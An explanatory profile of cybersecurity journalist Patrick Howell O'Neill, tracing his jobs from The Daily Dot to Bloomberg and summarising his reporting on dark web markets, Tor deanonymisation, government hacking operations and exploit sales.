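# Patrick Howell O'Neill: the career of a cybersecurity journalist

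## What posts has Patrick Howell O'Neill held, and when?

Patrick Howell O'Neill is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity, including hacking, online crime, surveillance, and what governments do about them. He spent most of his career at technology and security publications. He then left journalism for about three years to work as an analyst at MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and returned to reporting in 2025, when Bloomberg News hired him. On his 2020 MIT Technology Review author page, *Patrick Howell O’Neill*, he described himself as a journalist "focused on topics ranging from national security to personal privacy".

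### The terms of his beat

*Tor* is free software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteer-run computers. It wraps the traffic in layers of encryption, and each computer removes one layer, revealing only the address of the next stop. The first computer receives the user's address and the last receives the destination, but none receives both.

The *dark web* consists of websites that people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor. The software relays traffic for both the visitor and the site, so neither can locate the other. Silk Road, the drug market that O'Neill covered early in his career, ran this way until the FBI closed it in October 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Silk Road (marketplace)*. In his early stories, O'Neill calls the dark web the "dark net" or "Deep Web". Strictly, the deep web is everything that search engines do not index,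 most of it ordinary material such as private email and bank accounts.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is the code or method for using it. Many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit, so a security reporter has to ask about both. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the product's maker, so no fix exists when somebody first uses it (the maker has had zero days to repair it). Journalists also use the word loosely for flaws that become public before a fix is ready, as in the headline of one of O'Neill's last stories for the news site CyberScoop, "Zero-day in popular video surveillance technology goes public, unpatched".

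*Commercial spyware* is surveillance software that private companies sell to governments for breaking into phones and computers. An exploit for a zero-day is an especially valuable way to get it onto a device, because even a careful target who keeps their software updated has no fix to install.

### The career in outline

No single profile covers all of O'Neill's jobs. Several of the firmest dates come from Talking Biz News, where Chris Roush records hirings and departures in business journalism. Others come from employers' own pages or, where those give no date, from bylines. A first byline proves that he had started by that day, but a last byline is weaker evidence of when he left, since publications sometimes run a piece after its writer has gone.

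| Employer | Title | Place | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Dot | Senior writer or staff writer (profiles differ) | Not public | By October 2013 (earliest known byline) | October 2016 |
| CyberScoop | Cybersecurity reporter | San Francisco | 24 October 2016 | About 21 September 2018 (last listed byline) |
| Gizmodo | Journalist | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Aspen Institute | Journalist | Not public | Not public | Not public |
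| MIT Technology Review | Senior editor for cybersecurity | Washington | Before 27 January 2020 (bylines) | August 2022 |
| MITRE | Lead cyber operations analyst | Not public | About mid-2022 | About June 2025 |
| Bloomberg News | Cybersecurity reporter | Washington (weak source) | About June 2025 | Latest known post |

### The Daily Dot, 2013 to 2016

O'Neill worked for The Daily Dot, an online publication about internet culture and technology, until October 2016, when he joined CyberScoop. The Daily Dot's profile of him, *Patrick Howell O’Neill*, gives that end date but no start date, so the start has to be inferred from his bylines. His earliest known article there, *The definitive history of Silk Road*, refers to a federal indictment of the market's alleged founder "filed last week". It almost certainly dates from October 2013, the month the FBI shut the site. The next firm date is January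 2014, given for his story about a heroin dealer on the same market in *The Final Confessions of a Silk Road Kingpin*, an entry in Longform's directory of long-form journalism.

Roush (2016), in *CyberScoop hires cybersecurity reporter*, printed a message of 24 October 2016 from Greg Otto, then managing editor of CyberScoop, O'Neill's next employer. Otto wrote that O'Neill had covered stories at the Daily Dot "for over three years", which implies that he started before 24 October 2013. He could therefore have written the Silk Road history in his first weeks in the job, or he could have arrived some months earlier. All of this evidence is consistent with a start in 2013, but it doesn't establish the month.

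Sources differ on O'Neill's title at the Daily Dot. The Daily Dot calls him a former senior writer, while Roush calls him a staff writer in both *O’Neill, who covered cybersecurity, departing MIT Tech Review* (2022) and *Bloomberg hires O’Neill to cover cybersecurity* (2025). Roush's notices count as one piece of evidence because they share nearly the same paragraph of career history, and the employer's own title deserves more weight. Both titles may be correct, since he could have joined as a staff writer and later been promoted, though no dated record of a promotion is public. Otto doesn't give a title, but calls him "one of the best cybersecurity reporters at the outlet".

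According to Otto's message, near the end of his time at the Daily Dot, O'Neill belonged to its Layer 8 section and had recently started a podcast about how governments spy on dissidents. The site's archive of Silk Road stories, its fullest dated run of his work from 2016, has six of his bylines between 7 May and 26 August. It also has a first-person piece about creating a new digital identity, dated 9 February 2017, when he had been at CyberScoop for more than three months. He may have written it before he left the Daily Dot or as a freelancer, but it does not extend his time on the staff, because the Daily Dot and Otto agree that he left in October 2016.

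### CyberScoop, 2016 to 2018

CyberScoop is a trade news site for people who work in cybersecurity and security policy. O'Neill's job there is the only one whose start date the employer recorded on the day itself. Otto wrote on 24 October 2016 that "his first day is today". He assigned O'Neill to the San Francisco office, which the company wanted to build up, to cover the relationship between government and the technology industry, including joint efforts by Silicon Valley and Washington to fix the internet's security problems.

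Roush's notices of 2022 and 2025 differ slightly, stating that O'Neill covered cybersecurity for CyberScoop *from* Silicon Valley and Washington. He may have moved east, or split his time between the cities, before he left. The wording is at least as likely to be a condensed recollection of the original assignment, in which he was based in San Francisco and Washington was part of what he covered. CyberScoop's author page, *Patrick Howell O'Neill*, still lists him in San Francisco above his last stories for the site, though sites do not always keep such lines up to date.

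Nobody seems to have announced his departure, so the end date is inferred from his last listed byline. The newest story on that author page is CyberScoop's *Operator of ‘VirusTotal for criminals’ gets 14-year prison sentence*, about a Latvian man who ran a service that let criminals test whether antivirus programs would catch their software. O'Neill wrote that the court passed sentence "on Friday". Security Affairs' *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service*, an earlier article on the man's conviction, gives the sentencing date as 21 September 2018, a Friday. Cyware's *Operator of 'VirusTotal for criminals' gets 14-year prison sentence* (2018), an aggregator's link to the same story, is dated 22 September. So O'Neill was still writing for CyberScoop almost exactly 23 months after his first day, and he probably left soon afterwards.

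### Gizmodo and the Aspen Institute

The record is thinnest for the sixteen months after that story. O'Neill worked at Gizmodo, a technology news site, and at the Aspen Institute, a US non-profit that brings together officials, executives and scholars to discuss public policy, at some point before he joined MIT Technology Review. Very little else about either job is public.

The only evidence that O'Neill worked at Gizmodo is one sentence in *Patrick Howell O'Neill*, MIT Technology Review's speaker biography for its EmTech conference, which describes him as "a journalist at the Aspen Institute, CyberScoop, and Gizmodo" before he joined the magazine. Roush doesn't mention Gizmodo in either notice. But the biography also omits the Daily Dot, where O'Neill had spent more than three years, so neither account is complete and Roush's omission is a poor reason to doubt the Gizmodo job. The magazine,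 as O'Neill's employer, was also well placed to get his history right.

It is harder to establish when O'Neill worked at Gizmodo. If the biography lists his jobs from newest to oldest, he worked there before CyberScoop, while he was on the staff of the Daily Dot. Otto wrote that O'Neill came to CyberScoop from the Daily Dot and did not mention Gizmodo. So either the list is in no particular order or the Gizmodo work was a sideline. A staff job at Gizmodo would fit best between September 2018 and January 2020, but this is inferred only from a gap in the record.

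The Aspen Institute job fits the same gap better. Both Roush and the magazine list the institute first among his earlier employers, ahead of CyberScoop, and such lists usually start with the most recent job. The institute has a cybersecurity and technology programme, whose founding director was the journalist and historian Garrett Graff, according to Aspen Institute's *Garrett Graff*. No public source places O'Neill in that programme or describes what he wrote, though a security reporter would fit there. The magazine gives his role as "journalist", while Roush wrote only that he "worked at" the institute.

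### MIT Technology Review, to August 2022

O'Neill was senior editor for cybersecurity at MIT Technology Review, a magazine about new technology owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked from Washington. The magazine used the same speaker biography, with that title, on more than one of its event pages, but the biography is undated and does not show when he received the title. The firmest date for it is August 2022, when Roush called him "cybersecurity senior editor" in the notice of his departure. The biography also describes him as a "cybersecurity reporter" directly under the job title of senior editor. This may not be an error, since magazines often give "editor" titles to people who mainly report, and he was certainly filing stories of his own.

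No profile gives a start date for his job at MIT Technology Review, but he had started before 27 January 2020. A snapshot of his author page there shows his ten newest stories at the time, published between 27 January and 12 March, and another copy of the page links to the rest. The earliest of the ten is about a free antivirus program that sold its users' data. At ten stories in about six weeks, he was already working at full pace. He probably started after September 2018, the date of his last listed CyberScoop byline.

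Roush reported on 19 August 2022 that O'Neill "is leaving the news organization", but did not say where he was going. O'Neill's last working day could have been before or after that date. The notice lists national security, election security, geopolitics and personal security as the subjects he had covered. Its photo caption misnames him "Patrick Howard O'Neill", which could mislead anyone searching by name.

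### MITRE and Bloomberg News, from 2022

O'Neill's next job was outside journalism. In his notice of 9 June 2025, Roush wrote that O'Neill had been at MITRE "for the past three years as lead cyber operations analyst". Exactly three years would put his start in June 2022, two months before the news that he was leaving the magazine, so Roush most likely rounded up from a little under three years. Security specialists know MITRE for the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities, but no public source connects O'Neill with that or any other project.

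Roush's notice is the best evidence that Bloomberg News hired O'Neill as a cybersecurity reporter. Roush gives no start date or city. Roush wrote that O'Neill "has been at MITRE", and the present perfect leaves open whether O'Neill had already changed jobs when the notice appeared.

CyberExperts' *Bloomberg Strengthens Cybersecurity Coverage with Experienced Journalist O’Neill* gives a more exact start date, 2 June 2025, and places him in Washington. The date is plausible, since it was a Monday, one week before Roush's notice. But the article has no named author and cites nobody for the date, and most of it is general comment on why a financial news agency would want a security reporter. Until Bloomberg or O'Neill confirms the day, "about June 2025" is as precise as the evidence allows. The Washington location comes from the same article, though it is likely enough for a reporter whose beat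 includes federal agencies. He was at work by 4 November 2025, the date of the earliest story on his author page at Bloomberg Government, the company's news and information service on federal policy.

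## What did he report at the Daily Dot and CyberScoop?

At the Daily Dot, O'Neill wrote mostly about the dark web. He covered what people bought and sold there, how police caught them, and how law-abiding readers could use similar tools to protect their privacy. At CyberScoop he wrote more about governments and security companies. His most contentious story there, written with a colleague in March 2018, was about an American hacking operation against ISIS that a Russian antivirus company had exposed.

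### Drug markets and privacy advice

The Daily Dot's archive has stories by O'Neill going back to 8 August 2013. It dates his history of Silk Road to 11 October, nine days after the FBI seized the market. New markets soon opened and closed, and O'Neill wrote in *The real chink in Tor’s armor* (2014) that they stole millions of dollars from buyers and sellers.

By 2015 and 2016 he was writing as much about the people around the drug trade as about the markets. He covered a drug market that had survived the war in Ukraine, women who bought drugs online because their dealers threatened them, and a Finnish charity that offered Tor users help with substance abuse. He also followed the aftermath of Silk Road, writing in June 2016 about a memoir by a man named Green. The market's operator had allegedly paid $80,000 to have Green killed for cooperating with police. According to The Daily Dot's listing,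 that August he covered the extradition of a Silk Road administrator known as "Libertas" and, two weeks later, a $2.26 million Finnish drug ring whose smugglers had allegedly used birdhouses.

He wrote advice for ordinary readers, including a "tourist's guide" to Tor in August 2013 and instructions in November 2015 for stopping "Google and the police" from tracking them.

### Freedom Hosting and Eric Marques

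O'Neill followed the case of Freedom Hosting for more than six years, at two publications. The service rented server space to dark web sites. By some estimates it hosted up to half of all dark web sites in 2013, O'Neill wrote in *A dark web tycoon pleads guilty. But how was he caught?* (2020). Its customers included a hacking and fraud forum, a money-laundering operation and a legal email service, TorMail. It also hosted sites that shared images of child abuse, so the FBI called its alleged operator, the Irishman Eric Eoin Marques, the world's largest "facilitator" of such material.

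The Record's *Freedom Hosting admin gets 27 years in prison for hosting child pornography* dates Marques's arrest to July 2013, about a week before all the sites went down on 3 August. Hours before they did, some users noticed unfamiliar code in the pages. It attacked a vulnerability in Firefox, which Tor's browser is based on. Tor can't protect people whose computers are running hostile code that reveals their address. Firefox's developers had fixed the flaw almost two months earlier, so the exploit worked only on people who had not updated. On 13 September 2013, O'Neill reported that the FBI had admitted in court that the code was its own.

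The seizure also gave the FBI a large store of private email, because TorMail kept its messages on Freedom Hosting's servers in France. O'Neill's January 2014 article *The FBI is using captured TorMail emails in criminal investigations* explained how this became known. Investigators were pursuing a Florida man who allegedly sold counterfeit credit cards and took orders at a TorMail address. They got a warrant to search the TorMail database, which the FBI already had. O'Neill credited the discovery to Wired, where Kevin Poulsen had published *If You Used This Secure Webmail Site, the FBI Has Your Inbox* the same day.

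O'Neill's own contribution was to ask what the seizure meant for Silk Road, some of whose most successful dealers had used TorMail. Many had never learned to encrypt their messages, and he had "no doubt" that the messages contained names and addresses in plain text. That was a reasonable inference about careless customers, but he also wrote that the FBI was reading all of the emails, which a single warrant in one fraud case can't prove.

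### How police catch Tor users

These cases made some users suspect that the authorities had broken Tor itself. O'Neill first addressed this in a short 2014 piece based on a Wall Street Journal report, *You are Tor’s weak point—and law enforcement knows it*. He returned to it at length in *The real chink in Tor's armor*, published on 2 October 2014, exactly a year after the fall of Silk Road. Drawing on hundreds of raids and arrests over eight years, he concluded that the software's biggest weakness had always been the person using it.

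Part of the article is about volunteers who ran exit nodes, the last computers in Tor's chain and the only ones whose addresses a destination site can see. Police who trace illegal traffic therefore find the volunteer. German police raided seven computing centres in 2006 for this reason, and later returned the hardware. In July 2014 a court gave William Weber, an Austrian volunteer, three years' probation for abetting the spread of child pornography. Prosecutors had chat logs in which he recommended Tor for hosting anything, including child pornography, though he said they had taken the remark out of context.

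With drug dealers, the errors were usually mundane:

- Postal workers noticed a heroin seller who parked in front of the post office's security cameras, bought stamps in bulk and addressed her packages in recognisable handwriting.
- The administrators of a market called the Farmer's Market used an "encrypted" email company that was able to decrypt their messages, and did so when police served it with a subpoena.
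- Silk Road's staff had given their boss proof of identity, which the FBI acquired along with his computer.
- A doctor who allegedly sold prescription pills used the same username on Silk Road and eBay.

O'Neill put the Firefox attack in the same category because it affected people who had not updated their browser. Leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, described a similar method of attacking old versions of the browser rather than the Tor network.

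The argument is convincing for buyers, sellers and visitors. It is weaker for hidden servers, as O'Neill partly acknowledged. He limited his claim to "almost all the cases we know about", and police decide which methods to make public. The FBI said that Silk Road's server had revealed its location because its owner had misconfigured it, while critics suspected that agents had hacked it. O'Neill called the fall of Freedom Hosting "one of the big question marks in Tor history".

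### The question he returned to in 2020

Marques wanted to stand trial in Ireland. O'Neill reported in December 2013 that the Irish authorities would not try him, and in September 2014 that he faced extradition to the United States. In May 2015 O'Neill covered the defence's use of Marques's autism diagnosis. Marques did not reach the United States until March 2019, according to The Record. He pleaded guilty in Maryland on 6 February 2020, Kunzelman (2020) reported for the Associated Press in *Man called largest child porn ‘facilitator’ by the FBI pleads guilty*.

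O'Neill's article on the plea appeared two days later in MIT Technology Review. Court papers referred to an "investigation in 2013" that had found the address of a server in France, which led the FBI to Marques. Nobody would explain how the investigators had found the address, though Marques blamed the NSA. Defence lawyers said the government had given them only "vague details", and late, because the techniques had been classified until recently. A Justice Department spokesperson told O'Neill that the letter containing those details was "not in the public record".

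O'Neill gave two reasons to care about the method even without sympathy for Marques. First, Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that defendants must be able to test the methods used against them. Second, if the FBI had used a flaw in Tor and kept it secret, the flaw could still expose other users, dissidents as well as criminals. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a vulnerability or keep it for its own use. O'Neill cited a 2017 case in which prosecutors dropped all charges of child exploitation rather than reveal how they had located a Tor user.

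The summary under the headline said that the FBI had found Marques by "breaking" Tor, and somebody copied the whole article to Tor's discussion list under the heading *Tor Speculated Broken by FBI Etc*. The evidence showed only that investigators had got past the anonymity of one server. A configuration mistake could have given the server away, as the FBI said had happened with Silk Road. The court later sentenced Marques to 27 years, and The Record noted that the method was still unknown.

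### A wider beat at CyberScoop

In the profile that The Daily Dot kept of him after he moved to CyberScoop, O'Neill wrote, "I cover the security industry, national security and law enforcement." His law enforcement coverage still included dark web markets. In July 2017 he reported the fall of AlphaBay, which DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017) described as a major source of fentanyl and heroin with hundreds of thousands of users. In his follow-up, CyberScoop's *Fall of AlphaBay raises ‘a different balance of power’*, he looked at where those users would go next. He named three front-runners, among them Hansa, which had taken in so many "refugees" that it had to close registration temporarily. On 20 July it emerged that Dutch police had been secretly running Hansa for the past month (Krebs on Security, 2017), so the refugees O'Neill described had been signing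 up to a site under police control.

He also interviewed Andrew Lewman, former executive director of the Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains Tor. *The real chink in Tor's armor* had earlier quoted Lewman warning police not to assume that only criminals use the software. By the time CyberScoop published the interview on 22 May 2017, Lewman had left the organisation and was saying that criminal use of Tor had "become overwhelming". He put the criminal share of activity on "onion sites and other dark nets" at 95 percent.

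It is unclear whether the Tor Project answered Lewman directly. Its co-founder Roger Dingledine in effect made the opposing case in a BBC interview that August, though he was not replying to Lewman. Lee (2017), in *Defending Tor*, quoted him as saying that about 97% of Tor traffic goes to ordinary websites such as Facebook and Wikipedia, and only 3% to the dark web. Both men could be right, because Lewman was estimating how much of the activity on dark web sites is criminal, while Dingledine was estimating how much Tor traffic goes to those sites. The Tor Project's general position, given in *What about criminals*, is that criminal intent lies with people and not with their tools.

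Much of the new work concerned Congress. In October 2017 O'Neill's CyberScoop article *‘Hacking back’ legislation is back in Congress* explained a bill to let companies "hack back", meaning break into their attackers' computers. US law forbids anyone to access a computer without authorisation, even a victim looking for stolen files. The bill would have let victims identify and disrupt their attackers and destroy their own stolen data, provided they caused no financial harm or other collateral damage. Companies would have had to report most such operations, and the law would have expired after two years. The main objection in the article came from Bobby Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, who warned that victims might blame the wrong party or damage bystanders' computers. Attackers often work through other people's machines, so a company may well reach an innocent party first.

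He also wrote about encryption that month, covering a severe weakness in Wi-Fi security that let hackers eavesdrop. In March 2018 he wrote about China's national vulnerability database, which is supposed to warn the public about flaws. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on hackers, described how China checked whether serious flaws would be useful to its spies before publishing them. The database's managers later changed the original publication dates, which hid the delays. The headline on O'Neill's story called the database "merely a tool" of the intelligence agencies. This went further than the research, which found interference with high-threat vulnerabilities but did not show that the rest of the database was a sham.

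His earliest known piece about AI also dates from 2017. In CyberScoop's *AI now detects the majority of new malware on Android*, Adrian Ludwig, who ran Android security at Google, said that machine learning had produced 55% of the previous week's new malware detections, up from about 5% six months before. Google had replaced a few broad models with hundreds of narrow ones, each designed to detect one family of malware. Analysts could now investigate programs with fewer than ten installations, which they would once have put aside. Over the year, the share of devices with user-installed malware fell from 0.63% to 0.25%.

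*AI helping drive down Android malware infection rate* (SC Media, 2017) credited AI with the fall in infections. Ludwig's figures show only that the two changes happened together, and a count of detections leaves out malware the models missed. O'Neill quoted Ludwig's warning that machine learning "is not pixie dust", and added that no model could fix the problem of most Android devices running years-old versions of the system.

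### The Slingshot report

O'Neill reported repeatedly on Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company. In July 2017 he reported that the Trump administration had removed it from a list of approved government vendors, and he later covered congressional hearings on it. US officials suspected that Russian intelligence used the company to gather information, which Kaspersky denied. Congress then banned its products from federal agencies, and Kaspersky sued.

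On 9 March 2018, while that lawsuit was under way, Kaspersky published research on a spying campaign it called Slingshot. For at least six years, the attackers had broken into routers and used them to infect computers in Africa and the Middle East. Kaspersky did not say which country was responsible. Eleven days later, O'Neill and Chris Bing identified it as the United States in CyberScoop's *Kaspersky’s ‘Slingshot’ report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation*, to which Greg Otto contributed. They wrote that Slingshot belonged to the US military's Joint Special Operations Command, better known for commando raids, and that it collected information on members of ISIS and al-Qaeda. The targets sent messages from internet cafés in developing countries, so the operators infected the cafés' computers.

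The reporters relied on current and former US intelligence officials for the central claim. The officials declined to be named because the programme was classified. The supporting evidence was circumstantial. One Slingshot component was called "Gollum", a name that also appears in a leaked NSA memo for a partner agency's tool. The malware abused software drivers in a way that researchers had documented in only two other groups, which they link to the NSA and the CIA. Leaked CIA documents showed that the agency was interested in the same make of router. This evidence points towards American intelligence but does not identify the Joint Special Operations Command, so that part of the story depends on the officials. The NSA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the command's parent organisation declined to comment.

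The scale of the operation is also uncertain. O'Neill and Bing wrote that it had compromised thousands of devices. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky had identified roughly 100 targeted people and organisations, mainly in Kenya and Yemen.

Kaspersky did not answer CyberScoop's questions about whether it had known who was behind the operation. A source close to the company said that some researchers may have suspected an English-speaking intelligence alliance but could not have been sure from technical evidence. After publication, Kaspersky told Sputnik (2018), a Russian state outlet, that it knew neither the attackers nor the victims because its data was anonymised. But a senior US intelligence official had already told CyberScoop, "It's clear by the way they wrote about this that they knew". He offered no proof beyond the company's skill and the wording of its report, and his government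 was fighting Kaspersky in court at the time.

The company pleaded ignorance, but its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, also defended publication outright in a story that Bing wrote for CyberScoop on 28 March, saying, "We see it's a fish, and we have to catch it." Several American security researchers who spoke to O'Neill and Bing took a similar view, because customers pay an antivirus company to stop attacks, whoever is behind them. A company that made exceptions for counterterrorism would have to guess attackers' motives from their code and decide which governments to trust. Officials replied that the disclosure might get soldiers killed. One former official said that standard procedure was to "kill it all with fire once you get caught", so the Americans had probably already abandoned some of the infrastructure.

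However, Kaspersky could have protected its customers by blocking the malware without publishing a report, although other victims would then have had no warning. CyberScoop faced a similar choice. Kaspersky had described the campaign without saying who was behind it. O'Neill and Bing told the public, and therefore ISIS, that it was the US military, which had been watching internet cafés. The case for publishing was that the operation was already exposed and was the first known cyber-espionage campaign led by US special operations forces. O'Neill returned to the dilemma in 2021, when Google exposed a counterterrorism operation.

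## What did he report at MIT Technology Review?

At MIT Technology Review, O'Neill wrote short news stories about hacking and longer investigations into the people who find, sell and use zero-days. His author page shows that in February 2020 alone he covered the technical failure of Iowa's caucuses, where paper ballots saved the count, and a hackable voting app that had already been used in US elections. He explained how, according to the US government, the Chinese military had hacked the credit-reporting company Equifax. He also reported on a security flaw in a billion Wi-Fi devices and an attack that took a gas pipeline operator offline.

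In 2022, much of the news he covered came from the war in Ukraine. That spring, the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review carried his stories on Russia's hack of the satellite company Viasat an hour before the invasion and on a cyberattack meant to cut off Ukrainians' electricity.

### Tape on a speed limit sign

In a story about artificial intelligence on February 19, 2020, O'Neill reported that a two-inch piece of tape on a road sign could trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour. Shivangee Trivedi and Steve Povolny, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee, discovered this after working for 18 months on ways to fool the cameras in cars.

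McAfee tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both used a camera system from MobilEye, with its EyeQ3 chip, to read speed limit signs. Tesla's Speed Assist feature took the limit from the camera, and the driver could set the cruise control to match it. The researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up.

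Image recognition can fail this way because of how it learns. A typical system is a neural network, a program that learns to tell pictures apart by adjusting itself on many labelled examples. It uses the pixels of a new picture to calculate a score for each sign it knows, then picks the highest. Its training doesn't require it to rely on the features a person would use, such as the overall shape of a digit. A change that a driver would barely notice can therefore give the wrong sign a higher score than the right one, if it alters pixels that strongly affect the calculation. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack when it is deliberate.

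McAfee's team first practised on an image classifier in its laboratory. The classifier still recognised speed signs when the researchers covered part of them or put stickers in random places, but failed when they calculated the stickers' colour, size and position. They could not inspect MobilEye's software this way, but networks trained for similar tasks often rely on similar features, so an attack designed on one may work on another. The calculated stickers fooled the Tesla almost at once. The team then gradually reduced the number of stickers from four to the single strip of tape. The tape is a cruder trick, since it makes a 3 look a little more like an 8, but many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it.

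O'Neill also described earlier attacks in a passage quoted in TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot hackers trick car to accelerate to 85MPH, with tape*. Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had used stickers to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph sign. In 2019, hackers put stickers on a road to make a Tesla veer into the wrong lane.

The tape result is now out of date, and even in 2020 it applied only in limited conditions. McAfee's testers braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The trick seemed to work only with the first version of the cruise control, when the driver double-tapped a lever to switch it on. McAfee had told Tesla and MobilEye about it in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to fix the existing cars. However, a 2020 vehicle with MobilEye's latest camera read the altered sign correctly in a brief test, and Tesla's newest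 models no longer used MobilEye. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time", a caution missing from O'Neill's headline, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*.

### Google and the counterterrorism operation

In March 2021, O'Neill returned to a question that Kaspersky's Slingshot report had raised three years earlier, whether a security company should expose hackers who may be fighting terrorism. This time an American company, Google, had published two blog posts about an expert group that had used 11 zero-days in nine months to break into iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. The hackers had planted malicious code on websites to infect visitors' devices, a method known as a "watering hole" attack. Google did not say who the hackers were, whom they were after or which sites they had used.

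In MIT Technology Review's *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021), O'Neill reported that Google had ended an active counterterrorism operation by hackers working for a Western government. Some Google employees, he wrote, argued that counterterrorism missions should not be publicly disclosed, while others thought that the company was within its rights and that publication made the internet safer.

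He introduced the central claim with the words "has learned" and did not describe his source, even in general terms. He also did not name the government or its targets. He quoted an anonymous former senior US intelligence official, who spoke mainly about Western operations in general and said that "certain hallmarks" in the code made them recognisable. The official also said that not all US allies can rebuild an operation quickly, which suggests that the hackers worked for an ally rather than the United States.

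Google neither confirmed nor denied the account. A spokesperson said that Project Zero, its team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, shares research to improve defences and does not identify attackers. O'Neill pointed out that this answer left out Google's Threat Analysis Group, which had also worked on the case and does identify attackers. He reported that the teams knew who the hackers and targets were. He could not establish whether Google had warned any government before it published.

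The former official argued that companies should leave such an operation alone, rather than treat it like an authoritarian state's hacking, because Western intelligence agencies work under democratic oversight and legal controls. But Michael Daniel, White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, told O'Neill that other Western democracies often supervise their agencies much less than the United States does. That weakens the official's argument if the hackers worked for an ally.

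Google reasoned that other attackers would eventually use the same flaws, so fixing them was always right. As with Slingshot, the company could have protected users without publishing. O'Neill reported that some security companies do this, cleaning up "friendly" malware without telling anyone.

The argument went on for years. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE) included the episode in its collection of cyber law cases. Its entry, *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, cites O'Neill's article and includes the concern that other skilled hackers might have found the same flaws. The Pwnie Awards, which are mock and serious prizes in the security field, gave Google the award for lamest vendor response. *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Lamest Vendor Response* (2022) quotes O'Neill's opening summary as the reason. The security researcher Michael Coppola later wrote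 a long essay criticising Google for destroying an ally's capabilities. Pixel Envy's commentary on the essay, *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*, describes fixing the flaws as technically right but politically and ethically fraught.

### The prize-winning iPhone exploit

Six weeks after the Google story, O'Neill explained how an exploit from a public hacking contest came to be used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. At contests such as Pwn2Own in Vancouver, hackers win prizes for exploiting unknown flaws, and the organisers give the details to the affected companies so that the flaws can be fixed. Chinese teams had dominated these events. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, complained that a vulnerability becomes useless once a hacker has shown it abroad. The Chinese government then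 banned the country's researchers from foreign contests, and a Chinese contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in November 2018.

In MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (2021), O'Neill followed the exploit that won the first Tianfu Cup. Its creator, the Qihoo 360 researcher Qixun Zhao, called it "Chaos" and received $200,000. It began with a flaw in the Safari browser and then took over the kernel, the core of the iPhone's operating system, so a victim only had to open a web page. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. That August, Google described five sets of iPhone exploits it had found in real attacks, one of them very similar to Chaos. Other journalists soon reported that the victims were Uyghurs and the attackers were linked to the Chinese government. Apple confirmed the attacks had lasted about two months, which matches the time between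 the contest and Apple's fix.

According to Threatpost, O'Neill's sources told him that the US government had collected details of how the hackers used Chaos against Uyghurs and had quietly informed Apple. Apple had already concluded on its own that the exploit from the contest and the one used in the attacks were the same. O'Neill's reporting went further than Google's public comparison, which noted only a resemblance.

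Qixun denied any involvement. He told O'Neill that he could not remember who had received the code after his win, and suggested that the attackers had probably used it after Apple's fix. Google's and Apple's accounts contradict him on the timing, but they don't show that he gave the exploit to anyone. Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to help the intelligence agencies when asked, so somebody else at the contest or at his company could have handed it over. O'Neill did not establish who did. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) went further than the path of one exploit can prove, concluding from his article that China had taken up such contests solely to find weapons against its least-liked residents.

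Stronger evidence of a regular system came in 2024, when internal files leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks on contract for the state. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) concluded from the leaks that the Tianfu Cup was probably feeding vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. When an entry was not yet a complete exploit, the ministry gave the code to private firms to finish. Lawfare said more cautiously that i-Soon's employees believed provincial security agencies passed exploits from the contest to contractors. The leaks support O'Neill's account of how the contest worked, though they don't show how Chaos reached the hackers.

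He was still reporting on the subject when he left the magazine in August 2022. One of his last stories in the Italian edition, dated August 20, was an exclusive about Chinese hackers who had attacked human rights groups for years.

### The American seller behind an Emirati spying campaign

Unlike China, which could draw on its own researchers, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had to buy hacking tools, and in September 2021 O'Neill identified an American company that had sold to it. In *This US company sold iPhone hacking tools to UAE spies*, he wrote that the country had paid more than $1.3 million in 2016 for an exploit against iMessage, Apple's messaging app, that gave complete control of an iPhone. The exploit was the main tool in a programme called Karma, whose operators used it against hundreds of targets, including dissidents, human rights activists and the country's geopolitical rivals.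 DarkMatter, which posed as a private company but worked as a spy agency, ran the programme with the help of American hackers.

Reuters had revealed Karma in 2019. The day before O'Neill's story appeared, the US government fined three former American intelligence and military personnel $1.68 million for working for the UAE without a licence. The government described the sale in detail in its court papers but did not name the seller. Vice reported that, according to the filing, a defendant named Baier had obtained an agreement from "U.S. COMPANY FOUR" in early 2016.

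Two people with knowledge of the matter told O'Neill that the company was Accuvant, a Denver security firm that had since become part of a larger firm, Optiv. An Optiv spokesperson replied that Optiv had cooperated fully with the Justice Department and was "not a subject of this investigation". O'Neill confirmed this but added that prosecutors had thought Accuvant's role important enough to describe at length. Optiv did not deny the sale in its published answer. Apple declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

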